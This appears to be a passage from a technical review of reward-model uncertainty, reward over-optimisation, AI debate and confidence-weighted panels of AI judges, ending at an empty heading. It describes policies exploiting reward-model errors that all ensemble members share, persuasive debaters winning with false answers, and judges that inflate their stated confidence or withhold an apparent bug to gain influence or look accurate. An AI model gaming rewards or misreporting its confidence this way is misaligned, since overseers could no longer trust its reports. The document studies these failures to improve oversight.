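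The training objective explains this. In an ordinary reward model, a two-point lead predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time. In a variance-predicting model, each reward is a random draw around its mean, and the noise pulls the predicted preference towards 50%. If both answers have a variance of 4, the same two-point lead implies only about 73%. Training therefore raises the variance for kinds of answers on which the labels are less consistent than the scores suggest. For any single pair, the labels would fit a one-point lead with no noise equally well, because that also implies 73%.

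This variance can be small even when an answer is unlike anything in the training data. The output layer computes it from the answer's features, and no training example teaches the model to output a large variance for unfamiliar features. If an unusual answer resembles answers on which annotators agreed, the model will output a small variance. A rule that follows the head with the smallest standard deviation, like the one Yan and colleagues used, therefore selects the head that predicts the least annotator disagreement, which may not be the most reliable head for that answer.

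Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, proposed a measure that does grow with distance from the training data. A reward model's last layer turns each answer into a list of numbers, e, and multiplies it by learned weights to get the score. Their uncertainty is

U = b √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e)

where the matrix M summarises the lists for all the training answers and b is a constant. If the training data contained many answers that point in the same direction as e, then U is small. If it contained few, U is large. In tests with a gold reward model, U tracked the gap between estimated and true reward.

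Zhang and colleagues also object that penalising every answer separately is too pessimistic. The worst plausible scores for two answers may require different weights in the last layer, and the two sets of weights cannot both be correct. They instead find a single set of plausible weights that minimises the policy's average reward over all its answers, relative to a set of reference answers, and train the policy on the reward those weights give.

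### How selection spoils accurate confidence

Even a correct variance becomes unreliable once the policy is trained against the scores. Suppose a reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed, and it reports their standard deviation correctly. The range within 1.96 standard deviations of its score then contains the true quality of 95% of answers. If the policy writes 32 equally good answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, that answer has the largest positive error. The range contains its true quality only if all 32 errors are below 1.96 standard deviations, which happens 44% of the time. With 100 answers, it happens 8% of the time.

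The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same problem for policies that learn from a model of their environment. In ordinary prediction, an error often has no further effect, but training a policy to maximise the prediction pushes it towards cases where the prediction is too high.

The damage done by a confidently wrong reward model depends on the rule for combining scores. Suppose each of five models greatly overrates a random 1% of answers, and reports the smallest variance of the five on those answers. The maximum-confidence rule would then inflate the reward of about 5% of answers. An overseer who checked a random sample would find the rule reliable about 95% of the time. But among 100 candidate answers, there is a 99% chance that at least one has an inflated reward, and that answer will probably be chosen. Taking the mean would reduce the same error to a fifth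 of its size. The worst-case rule would inflate a reward only if all five models overrated the same answer, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent.

A policy can still exploit the mean score of an ensemble of reward models. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes how a policy trained on this mean quickly finds answers that fool some members but not all. It also argues that more conservative training on a fixed dataset can make this worse when the policy later learns from new answers.

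Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put a limit on the effect for best-of-n sampling. If v is the variance of the ensemble's average error and the errors have no heavier tails than a normal distribution, the expected overstatement of the chosen answer's quality is at most

√(2v ln K)

where K is the number of candidates, plus any constant by which the ensemble overrates all answers to that prompt. The constant does not affect which answer wins. The limit grows slowly, so going from 32 candidates to 1,024 raises it by 41%. It still holds when each new candidate depends on earlier scores, but only if the errors stay just as well behaved given everything the search has already found. Reinforcement learning can violate this condition, because it shifts the policy towards the kinds of answers that the ensemble has overrated before.

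### One formula for the common rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three of Coste and colleagues' rules from one expression. They treat an answer's reward as a distribution of possible values, which an ensemble's scores can approximate. They then imagine an adversary who shifts probability towards the low values, but pays a cost of β times the KL divergence between the new distribution and the original. The lowest total the adversary can reach is

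r = −β ln E[exp(−R/β)]

where E is the average over the original distribution. If β is very large, the adversary can hardly change anything and r is the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary can put all the probability on the lowest score, and r becomes the worst case. If the distribution is normal, r is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

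The choice of rule therefore depends on the shape of the uncertainty and how bad the overseer expects the errors to be. Hahami and colleagues suggest setting β to the coefficient of the KL penalty already used in training, so that developers don't have to tune λ. They acknowledge that the two quantities serve different purposes and need not be equal.

The variance penalty can be a poor approximation when the reward models' scores fall into separate clusters. In one of the paper's illustrations, eight of ten reward models rate an answer highly and two flag it as suspect. If the eight give it 7 and the two give it 3, the mean is 6.2 and the variance is 2.56.

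| β | Full formula | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.06 | 6.07 |
| 1 | 4.54 | 4.92 |
| 0.25 | 3.40 | 1.08 |

In the bottom row, the variance penalty gives a reward below the lowest member score, 3. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the penalty as the default for small ensembles, because finer features of the distribution are harder to estimate than the variance. With five members, though, the variance estimate is typically off by about 71% of the true value.

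A second version of the formula, without the adversary, reverses both minus signs. For the same ten scores and β = 1, it gives 6.78, so uncertainty raises the reward above the mean. Disagreement among the members is therefore a reason for caution only if the overseer also expects the policy to exploit errors.

The formula does not produce inverse-variance weighting. It could use the members' reported variances if the overseer treated each member's report as a normal distribution and mixed the distributions with equal weights. For answer S in the earlier example, with β = 1, this gives a reward of 1.4, compared with 8.33 under inverse-variance weighting. The first member's small variance keeps the penalty on its own score from being large, but does not reduce the influence of the two low scores.

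Banerjee and colleagues use the ensemble's variance in another way, dividing by it instead of subtracting it. Each answer's training signal is

(R − c) / σ²

where R is its reward, σ² is the variance among the members and c is a weighted average of the rewards for the same prompt. An answer one point above c with a variance of 0.25 gets 4, while an answer three points above c with a variance of 9 gets 0.33. This looks like inverse-variance weighting, but it compares answers and not members. A member gains no influence by being more certain than the others.

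They trained two policies with a twenty-member ensemble and estimated the chance that training made each policy worse, as graded by a separate reward model. The figures below are for the largest policy change they allowed.

| Training signal | Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 38% | 64% |
| Reward minus 0.1 × variance | 37% | 62% |
| Reward divided by variance | 25% | 5% |

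The variance penalty barely helped, in contrast to Coste and colleagues' results. Dividing by the variance worked much better, especially for Qwen2.5. However, the proof that division minimises this risk covers only small changes to the policy. The method also depends on the reward models disagreeing where they are wrong. If they all overrate an answer by the same amount, the variance is small and the division strengthens the mistaken signal.

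### Does disagreement reveal error?

An early study, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022), found that disagreement among an ensemble's members only weakly predicted the ensemble's error. Gleave and Irving trained the ensembles on labels drawn from a model whose probabilities they knew, so they could measure each ensemble's error exactly. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in error rank. They suspected the members were too alike because they all started from the same pretrained model.

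*RewardUQ*, published in February 2026, compares four newer or cheaper methods under the same conditions:

- an ensemble of 20 small networks that share one fixed language model
- an ensemble of eight adapters, which are small trainable additions to a language model's layers
- a single model run 20 times with different parts switched off at random
- a single linear layer whose uncertainty comes from a formula much like Zhang and colleagues'

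Each method produces a score and an interval around it. The researchers count a comparison as confident if the two answers' intervals do not overlap. Scores of 5 and 8 are a confident comparison if each interval extends one point either way, but not if each extends two. They then rank the methods by

C / (W + 0.2(1 − W)) − F / ((1 − W) + 0.2W)

where W is the share of comparisons the model gets right, C is the share it gets right with confidence and F is the share it gets wrong with confidence. A model that is right 80% of the time, with C at 50% and F at 5%, scores 0.46. If F rises to 10%, the score falls to 0.32.

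The researchers trained the models on three sets of human or AI preferences and tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons. The linear layer did best in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of small networks on one training set. The starting model mattered more than the method. Both methods that keep the language model fixed improved considerably when they started from a model already trained to predict preferences. Most earlier studies had not used such a model.

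Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to greater overconfidence. When the ensemble of small networks started from a general-purpose model, the calibration error of its intervals also rose sharply at 32 billion parameters. An overseer therefore can't assume that a bigger reward model gives better uncertainty estimates.

*RewardUQ* deliberately did not test any of the methods while training a policy, to separate the quality of the uncertainty estimates from the complications of reinforcement learning. Its results show which intervals are informative on existing comparisons, but not which would remain informative after training had pushed a policy toward answers that the reward model overrates.

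### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether more varied ensemble members would solve the problem. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, using different random seeds. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, giving 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

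Ensembles of reward models picked better summaries when their members were pretrained separately. Each ensemble or single model picked the best of several summaries, and a larger reward model compared that pick with the original policy's summary. The pick won 90% of the time with separately pretrained members, 87.3% with members that shared their pretraining and 85.3% with an average single model. Combining the members' scores by mean, median or mean minus standard deviation made little difference, but using the lowest score was generally worse.

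The policy still learned to exploit errors that all the members shared. After training for helpfulness, about half of its answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Training for good summaries doubled their length. Training for factual accuracy produced short summaries with fewer numbers, which gave the policy fewer chances to be wrong. In each case all the members gave the changed outputs higher scores, so penalising disagreement could not prevent the change.

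Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same way. Their conclusions were less favourable to ensembles than those of Coste and colleagues, who had used labels from a gold model instead of human preferences. They also found that grading with a separate language model that had not seen the preference data revealed more over-optimisation than grading with the larger reward model trained on that data.

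Later work has explained this limit but not removed it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging unbiased reward models reduces how much a policy exploits their errors. If the models share a bias, averaging instead leads to the policy that best fits the biased average reward.

No weighting of the members' scores can remove a bias they all share, and Afrin and Shihab prove that no one can detect such a bias from the scores without outside evidence. If every member scores long answers two points too high, their scores are the same as those accurate members would give if long answers really were two points better.

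In one paper's tests, four evaluators were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. By its formula, searching through 181 answers against such an ensemble can overstate quality as much as searching through 32 against a single evaluator. A policy can therefore cancel the ensemble's benefit by searching through about six times as many answers.

They also had five evaluators choose among 32 answers, written by a small model, to each of 120 maths problems. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer. Choosing by the evaluators' mean score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems. The worst-case score, an uncertainty penalty and weights that account for correlated errors each gave 10.8%, or one more problem. Using only the evaluator that had looked best on separate data gave 7.5%, and its scores overstated the quality of the chosen answers more than the mean did. With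 so few correct choices, the test could have missed modest differences between the rules.

Maths problems have known answers that can expose a shared error, but open-ended prompts usually don't, and a second evaluator is a doubtful substitute. When Afrin and Shihab compared two outside evaluators from different model families, the evaluators' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Even with known answers, their method for certifying a limit on the ensemble's error gave no useful limit with 80 pairs of answers, and they estimate that it would need about 100,000.

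## Confidence in AI debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and decides which is right. The premise is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. In the medical example, the model arguing for B would point out the wrong dosage in A, and the judge would only have to check the dosage.

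Experiments on AI debate have given mixed results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review them in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They note that debate has helped judges when the debaters could see a source text that the judge could not, but it did not consistently beat asking the judge directly when everyone had the same information.

A debater's confidence is about whether it will win, while a judge's confidence is about which answer is right. If developers train models through debate, the judge's confidence also determines how strongly the training favours honesty. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, measure this as

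log p(true) − log p(false)

where p(true) is the probability the judge gives the true answer after a model has argued for it, and p(false) is the same for the false answer. When two identical debaters speak at the same time, both probabilities come from the same transcript and add up to one, so the difference is the judge's log-odds. A judge that gives the true answer 60% favours the honest debater by 0.41. A judge that gives the false answer 97% favours the dishonest one by 3.48, which cancels more than eight correct verdicts at 60%. With the Brier score, which Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used in their own small experiment, it would cancel about five.

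### Debaters who argue to win

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models debate six policy motions. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After every speech, each model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its own victory. There were 60 debates between different models, and 60 in each of three variations where a model debated a copy of itself.

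| Debate | Average bet after opening | Average bet after closing | Debates where both sides ended above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Copies, told that the opponent was equally capable | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Copies, told that their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Copies, with each bet shown to the opponent | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

These figures show overconfidence without relying on the AI jury's verdicts, which were unreliable. Jury members disagreed with one another and sometimes gave the same debate different verdicts. Only one side can win a debate, so calibrated bets would average 50% across the two sides, however lopsided the debates were. In debates between different models, the closing bets averaged 33 points above that.

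The models also became more confident after reading their opponents' objections, even when the prompt told them their chance of winning was exactly 50%. Asking them to consider how the opponent could win reduced the rise to about three points. Showing the bets to the opponent hardly changed the average, so bluffing does not seem to be the main cause.

In a debate between a true and a false answer, both debaters are likely to expect to win, so an overseer should not treat a debater's confidence as evidence for its answer.

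### Confident arguments for false answers

A judge may still respond to a debater's confident tone. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) tested this with questions that often elicit common misconceptions. One copy of a model explained the correct answer neutrally, and another argued forcefully for a false one without admitting any doubt. A third copy chose between them and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers rescaled this rating to a maximum of 1 and multiplied it by the token probability of the verdict.

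Their measure, the confidence-weighted persuasion override rate, is the sum of the judge's confidence on its wrong verdicts divided by the sum of its confidence on all verdicts. Suppose a judge gets three of ten verdicts wrong. If it is equally confident in all ten, the rate is 30%. If its confidence is 0.9 when wrong and 0.6 when right, the rate is 39%. Swapping those two confidence levels lowers the rate to 22%.

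Five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters all made some confident errors. Token probabilities were usually higher for correct verdicts, and in most models stated confidence ratings were too. However, Phi-4, one of the largest, was still fairly confident when it was wrong. Most of the models did best when arguments were limited to 90–120 words. The experiment puts the honest side at a disadvantage, since only the false side may use persuasion and neither side can reply. It does not show how often a judge would be misled if the honest debater could argue back.

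### Models that debate towards an answer

Researchers also use "debate" for a different procedure, in which several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. There is often no separate judge. Nobody assigns the models sides, so a model's confidence refers to whether its answer is right rather than whether it will win.

Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, tested whether the more confident of two models had the right answer. In their system, ConfMAD, each model gives its reasoning, an answer and a confidence score, and sees the other's scores. After an initial answer and two rounds of debate, the system adopts the more confident model's answer (the maximum-confidence rule).

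The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. It counts disagreements in which one model was right and the two had different confidence scores.

| Confidence score | Right model surer, before debate | Right model surer, after one round | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token probability | 129 of 212 (61%) | 27 of 99 (27%) | 80.1% |
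| Calibrated token probability | 263 of 394 (67%) | 100 of 174 (57%) | 83.5% |

With raw scores, the more confident model in a disagreement was usually right before the debate and usually wrong after one round. Disagreements in which the right model was more confident fell from 129 to 27, while those in which the wrong model was more confident fell only from 83 to 72. Debate seems to have settled most of the disagreements that trusting the more confident model would have decided correctly, but few of the others. With calibrated scores, the two counts fell more evenly, from 263 to 100 and from 131 to 74 respectively.

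The calibration method was Platt scaling, which uses questions with known answers to fit an S-shaped curve that converts raw scores to probabilities. For a single model, the curve normally keeps answers in the same order of confidence. It helps here by putting two models on a common scale. Earlier results on judges suggested that the lack of a common scale was the main obstacle to comparing them.

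Calibration also nearly doubled the number of disagreements counted, probably because raw scores were often tied. If two models both have a raw score of 100, separate calibration curves will favour the one that has been right more often at that score. Part of the gain may therefore come from the models' track records.

The same debate without confidence scores reached 80.5%, so raw token probabilities did not help on this test. Stated confidence did help, reaching 82.9% without calibration and 83.4% with it. Some of these gains came from the debate itself, since each model's final answers also improved when it could see the other's confidence. However, the baseline was weak because it chose at random whenever the two models still disagreed.

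*Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) tested the same selection rule on five tasks, with six pairs of open models per task. The rule scored about four points higher than the better single model on MMLU, but three to eight points lower on yes-or-no reading questions, hate speech detection and two tests of recognising a writer's stance. Debate without confidence scores had nearly the same gains and losses, so choosing the more confident model did little to help when debate made the answers worse.

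Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023), in *ReConcile*, used a confidence-weighted vote instead. ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2 discussed each question for up to three rounds and saw one another's explanations and stated confidence. The group's answer is the one with the largest total of

f(p₁) + f(p₂) + …

over the models that chose it, where p is a model's stated confidence and f is a fixed function that recalibrates it. The function can give high confidence much more weight. If it turned 95% into 0.8 and 80% into 0.3, for instance, one model at 95% would outvote two at 80%, by 0.8 to 0.6. With raw confidence, the two would win by 1.60 to 0.95.

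Chen and colleagues report that the recalibrated vote did only slightly better than a majority vote or a vote weighted by raw confidence. The weights matter only when the models still disagree, because the discussion stops once they all give the same answer. Lin and Hooi also object that a fixed function ignores differences in reliability between models. It can change how much 95% counts compared with 80%, but it gives a 95% the same weight whether the model is usually right or often wrong. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes an alternative, which is to train the models to report calibrated confidence and use it when they debate.

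Visible confidence also affects which model changes its answer in a debate. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated questions about cause and effect, and each was more likely to concede when the other was more confident. A model that conceded usually became much more confident in its new answer, while one that kept its answer did not become less confident after criticism. The debates still corrected many errors, including 577 cases in which the model that spoke first had been wrong with more than 90% confidence.

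### Panels that judge a debate

Carro and colleagues tested human and AI panels as judges of debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The debates covered 100 pairs of specific claims, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological topics. Judges chose a claim and stated their confidence from 0 to 100 before and after reading a three-round debate. The human experiments included 507 people.

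People often start with mistaken beliefs about such topics, but the AI judges mostly knew the answers. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85% of the time before reading anything and 79% after the debate. To give the judges mistakes to correct, the researchers implanted beliefs through the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives. One judge might be told that humans have built supersonic aircraft, and another that they have not. The debate would then be about a related question, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. Before the debate, 87% of the judges' answers matched their implanted beliefs.

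The AI panels consisted of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. A majority of one held the true belief in half of the panels and the false belief in the other half. If every judge had followed its implanted belief, a majority vote would have been right half the time.

| Panel and rule | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Three people, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
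| Three people, weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Three AI judges, majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% |
| Three AI judges, weighted by confidence | 52.5% | 55.3% |
| Seven AI judges, majority vote | 52.5% | 56.3% |
| Seven AI judges, weighted by confidence | 63.1% | 62.1% |

Both human gains over pre-debate accuracy were statistically significant (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests), but none of the changes in the AI panels was. The tests measured the effect of the debate, so they do not show that weighting beats a majority vote.

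The evidence for weighting people's judgments by confidence is thin. The researchers formed the human panels afterwards by grouping individual judgments from three of their experiments into 72 panels, each made up of three people who had read the same debate. Weighting by confidence was right in 47 panels and majority voting in 45. For panels of three AI judges, the difference was six panels out of 396, which was not significant after correction (p = 0.15).

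With seven AI judges, weighting was right on 23 more panels than a majority vote, but the gain depended on how the researchers composed the panels. Weighting raised accuracy from 21% to 43% when four of the seven judges held the false belief, but lowered it from 92% to 81% when four held the true belief. At these rates, weighting helps overall only if the majority holds a false belief in more than about a third of panels. That share was half in the experiment and would be lower on many real tasks.

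The implanted beliefs may also have made weighting look better. In the single-judge debates, Claude Sonnet 4's initial confidence averaged 87% when its implanted belief was true and 83% when it was false, perhaps because the false belief conflicted with what the model had learned in training. A misconception learned in training would not create that conflict. On Koriat's misleading items, where people's mistakes were not implanted, the more confident person was more often wrong.

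### What the judges' confidence followed

People's confidence after reading a debate was a useful filter. Carro and colleagues pooled individual human judgments and kept only those above a confidence threshold. Accuracy rose from 61% with no filter to 74% at a threshold of 75 and 75% at a threshold of 85. The highest threshold kept only 28% of the judgments, so an overseer using it would need another way to decide the rest.

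People's confidence also depended on how they received the arguments. In a comparison condition called consultancy, they questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one claim, which might be the false one. Their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%, while their accuracy fell from 51% to 49%. Among people who read a debate, confidence rose less, from 58% to 68%, but accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. An overseer who trusted the more confident group would therefore choose the consultancy judgments, which were less accurate.

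The AI judges' confidence mostly followed their implanted beliefs. With the two effects separated, judges after the debate were about 10 points more confident in verdicts that matched their beliefs, but only 3.5 points more confident in correct verdicts. Among judges with true beliefs, confidence predicted accuracy well, with an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.89. Among judges with false beliefs, the AUROC was between 0.10 and 0.37, meaning they tended to be less confident when they were right. An overseer who doesn't know which beliefs are true cannot tell which group a confident judge belongs to.

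Confidence did not reliably keep correct judges from giving way to the majority when the panel discussed its verdicts either. In panels of three copies of Claude, correct judges in the minority were more confident on average than incorrect ones (81.5 versus 78.7), but they gave way more often (29% versus 21% of the time). The difference in how often they gave way is only suggestive, because it was not significant after correction, even when the researchers adjusted for confidence (p = 0.22).

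Panels that mixed models from different developers showed the reverse. With seven judges, correct minority judges gave way 11% of the time and incorrect ones 28%. The mixed panels also had varied personas, such as different religions and political affiliations, so the improvement may not come only from mixing models.

### Collecting confidence before discussion

An overseer should collect each judge's verdict and confidence after the judge reads the debate but before it hears from the other judges. Reading the debate gave people new information, but talking to one another mostly made them more confident. In the discussions between people that Carro and colleagues studied, average confidence rose from 66% to 71%, while accuracy barely changed (63% before and 62% after).

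When three copies of Claude judged separately, weighting their verdicts by confidence gave 55.3% accuracy, significantly more than the 50.0% accuracy of their individual verdicts after an open discussion. Requiring the panel to agree reduced its accuracy from 49% to 44%. After open discussion in the single-model panels, confidence no longer distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones (AUROCs of 0.44 and 0.48).

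Discussion can also make confidence less reliable when models answer questions together. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), discussion raised stated confidence by 5.5 points when the final answer was right and by 10.5 when it was wrong, leaving wrong answers with nearly 90% confidence. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that confidence was less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones after debate. In the most extreme case, a Ministral model averaged 98% confidence on hard arithmetic problems but got only 14% of them right.

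Confidence may be uninformative even when it is collected early. *The Cost of Consensus* found correlations of 0.02 to 0.17 between confidence and correctness before any communication. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) found that stated confidence before discussion averaged 99.5% for right answers and 97.2% for wrong ones. An overseer who adopted the most confident answer in such a group would be relying on differences of a percentage point or two.

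Some evidence also favours waiting. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), the AUROC of confidence rose from 0.54 in the first round to 0.61 in the second. Both values are low, and the models mostly kept their earlier confidence. Second-round confidence correlated at 0.69 with first-round confidence and only 0.10 with correctness. Discussion more clearly helped Carro and colleagues' mixed panels of seven, raising their accuracy from 58% to 64%.

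If the judges discuss their verdicts, the overseer can keep their reports from both before and after the discussion. Elahi and colleagues do this with pairs of models, keeping each model's original answer unless debate raises its log-odds by more than a threshold, which they set using questions with known answers. If the two resulting answers differ, the system takes the one with the higher calibrated confidence. This method avoided most of the losses from debate on the ambiguous tasks, though it gained less on MMLU than debate alone. It also separated right answers from wrong ones better than combining the original answers without a debate.

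When the two models agree, the system adds their log-odds and multiplies the sum by a discount, because models that have read each other's reasoning are not independent. The median discount was 0.65. If both models are 80% confident in the same answer, their combined confidence is 86% with that discount, compared with 94% if they were independent.

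## Why a judge would claim more confidence than it has

Most of the overconfidence described so far came from judges that gained nothing by it. Weighting verdicts by confidence can also give a judge a reason to claim more confidence than its information supports, because doing so gives it more influence. The strength of this incentive depends on what the judge loses when it is wrong.

### Reporting the highest precision allowed

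Suppose a judge has an incentive to increase its share of the panel's weight. The incentive could come from a training reward or an instruction to get its verdict adopted, so the judge doesn't need to have desires. As noted earlier, a judge's share rises with the precision it states, however large its real errors are. If mistakes aren't penalized, the judge does best by reporting the highest precision the overseer accepts, even when it is guessing.

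The table applies this to the three judges from the earlier scoring example, whose real standard deviations are 2, 2 and 3. The overseer does not accept a stated standard deviation below 0.5.

| Reported standard deviations | Weights | Real error of the pooled score |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 3 (all honest) | 41%, 41%, 18% | 1.28 |
| 2, 2, 0.5 (the third exaggerates) | 6%, 6%, 89% | 2.67 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 (all exaggerate) | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.37 |

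One exaggerating judge doubles the panel's error. If all three exaggerate, their weights are equal again and the panel does as well as a plain mean, but the overseer can no longer tell from their reports which judge has found a wrong dosage and which is guessing. The formula also gives an error of 0.29, less than a quarter of the real one.

A judge that seeks influence loses it by reporting its uncertainty honestly. If the other two judges each report an uncertainty of 0.5, a judge that truthfully reports 2 gets 3% of the weight, but it would get 33% if it also reported 0.5.

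If every judge reports the highest confidence allowed, weighting their verdicts by log-odds becomes a majority vote. If the overseer instead follows the most confident judge, all the judges tie, and the overseer's tie-break decides the verdict.

All this assumes that the judge values influence for its own sake. If its reward depended only on whether the panel was right, it would do best to report its confidence honestly, because honest reports produce the most accurate weights.

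### Adding a penalty for confident errors

Now suppose a judge loses L whenever it claims top confidence and turns out to be wrong. Let g be the value of the extra influence it gets by claiming top confidence instead of reporting honestly, and p its chance of being right. It gets g either way and pays L with probability 1 − p, so it gains by bluffing when

g > (1 − p)L

If g = 1 and L = 2, a judge with p = 0.4 faces an expected penalty of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, which is more than the gain of 1, so it reports honestly. A judge with p = 0.6 faces an expected penalty of only 0.8, so it claims top confidence for a net gain of 0.2. The penalty deters the judge that is probably wrong, but an overseer who reads top confidence as 97% will still badly overestimate the judge at 60%.

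Rearranging the condition shows that judges bluff when p is above 1 − g/L, which is 50% when L = 2. A judge that chooses between two answers can always pick the more likely one, so its own estimate of p is never below 50%, and this penalty doesn't deter any of these judges. The next table shows the effect of larger penalties on judges whose chances of being right are spread evenly between 50% and 100%.

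| Penalty L, when g = 1 | Judges claim top confidence if p exceeds | Share that claim it | Their average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| 4 | 75% | 50% | 87.5% |
| 10 | 90% | 20% | 95% |
| 33 | 97% | 6% | 98.5% |

A large enough penalty for being wrong makes a judge's claim of top confidence believable, but the overseer learns only whether the judge's confidence is above or below a cut-off. For judges to report their actual confidence at every level, the penalty has to grow with the confidence they report, as it does under proper scoring rules.

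The overseer must also find out that the judge was wrong in order to penalise it. If the overseer checks one verdict in twenty, the expected penalty falls to a twentieth, and L must rise from 10 to 200 to keep the cut-off at 90%. A language model with fixed weights does not become more careful because an overseer has marked it down, so the penalty can work only if the overseer describes it in the prompt, trains the judge on it or uses it to decide which judges to keep.

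### What economists expect from self-interested experts

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that a sender can send without any direct loss and a receiver cannot verify. In the standard model, by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982), an informed sender sends a message to a receiver, who acts on it. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018) summarises the model's main results. If the sender and receiver always disagree about the best action, the sender can convey only which of a few ranges the truth lies in, and these ranges get coarser as the interests of the two diverge. A "babbling" equilibrium also always exists, in which the messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. The panel whose judges all report maximum confidence is in this position.

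Suppose a judge's chance of being right is equally likely to be anything from 50% to 100%. The judge wants the overseer to believe that the chance is 10 points higher than it is, and dislikes missing that target equally in either direction. The judge can then credibly send at most two distinct messages, "below 55%" and "above 55%", which lead the overseer to estimate the chance at 52.5% and 77.5% respectively. A judge at exactly 55% wants the overseer to believe 65%, which is midway between those estimates, so it has no preference between the messages. If the judge wanted to raise the overseer's estimate by 12.5 points or more, the overseer could learn nothing from its messages.

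An expert may care more about looking able than about the decision. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, study an expert who receives a private signal and sends a report to an evaluator. The evaluator later learns the truth and uses it to judge the expert's ability. They prove that this check almost never produces full honesty when signals vary continuously, because some signals make an expert look better than others.

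A judge that wants to look accurate can also withhold what it saw, rather than overstate its confidence. Suppose 90% of the code that reaches a judge is correct, and the judge reads code correctly 80% of the time. If it sees what looks like a bug, the code still has a 69% chance of being correct, so the judge is more likely to look accurate if it approves the code. In the simplest version of the model, with two signals and an expert who doesn't know its own ability, such a judge reports honestly only if between 20% and 80% of the code is correct. Outside that range its reports carry no information, so in this example the overseer never learns about the apparent bug.

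Judges exaggerate when they know how able they are and the evaluator takes their reports as their best estimates. Suppose answers usually deserve a 5, and two judges each have an impression of 9. A precise judge should move most of the way from 5 to 9 and report 8. An imprecise one should allow for its own noise and report 6. Large departures from 5 are therefore a sign of precision, so the imprecise judge can appear more precise by reporting 7 or 8. A rational evaluator allows for this exaggeration and is not fooled on average, but it learns less than the judge knows.

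In a companion paper, *Professional advice* (2006), Ottaviani and Sørensen model an expert whose signal varies continuously in strength. In equilibrium the expert sends at most two distinct messages, so it can convey the direction of its information but not its intensity. If AI judges behaved like these experts, their concern for reputation would leave the overseer with verdicts but no usable confidence figures to weight them by.

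People partly follow these predictions. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory experiment by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain and when evaluators assumed reports were truthful.

Tying influence to results can reward exaggeration. Ottaviani and Sørensen recount that in the late 1980s Bayarri and DeGroot studied experts whose weight was multiplied by the probability they had given to the actual outcome. Suppose ten judges start with equal weights, nine give answer A a 50% chance of being right, and the tenth believes the chance is 60%. If the tenth reports 60%, its expected share of the weight after the update is 10.3%. If it reports 100%, its share is 18.2% when A is right and zero when A is wrong, which averages 10.9%. A judge that maximises its average influence should therefore claim certainty. Ban, Azar and Mansour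 (2017), in *The Strategy of Experts for Repeated Predictions*, note Bayarri and DeGroot's finding that experts report honestly only if they value weight logarithmically, in which case they would never risk a weight of zero.

In these models, the effect of competition between experts depends on what they compete for. If experts' signals are independent given the truth and each wants a better reputation than the others, Ottaviani and Sørensen find that they report just as they would alone. Valsecchi describes their result that forecasters put too much weight on their private information when only the most accurate one wins, because a forecaster who is correct and far from the consensus shares the prize with fewer winners. An overseer who tests many judges and keeps only the best one is running this second kind of contest.

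### How audiences respond to confidence

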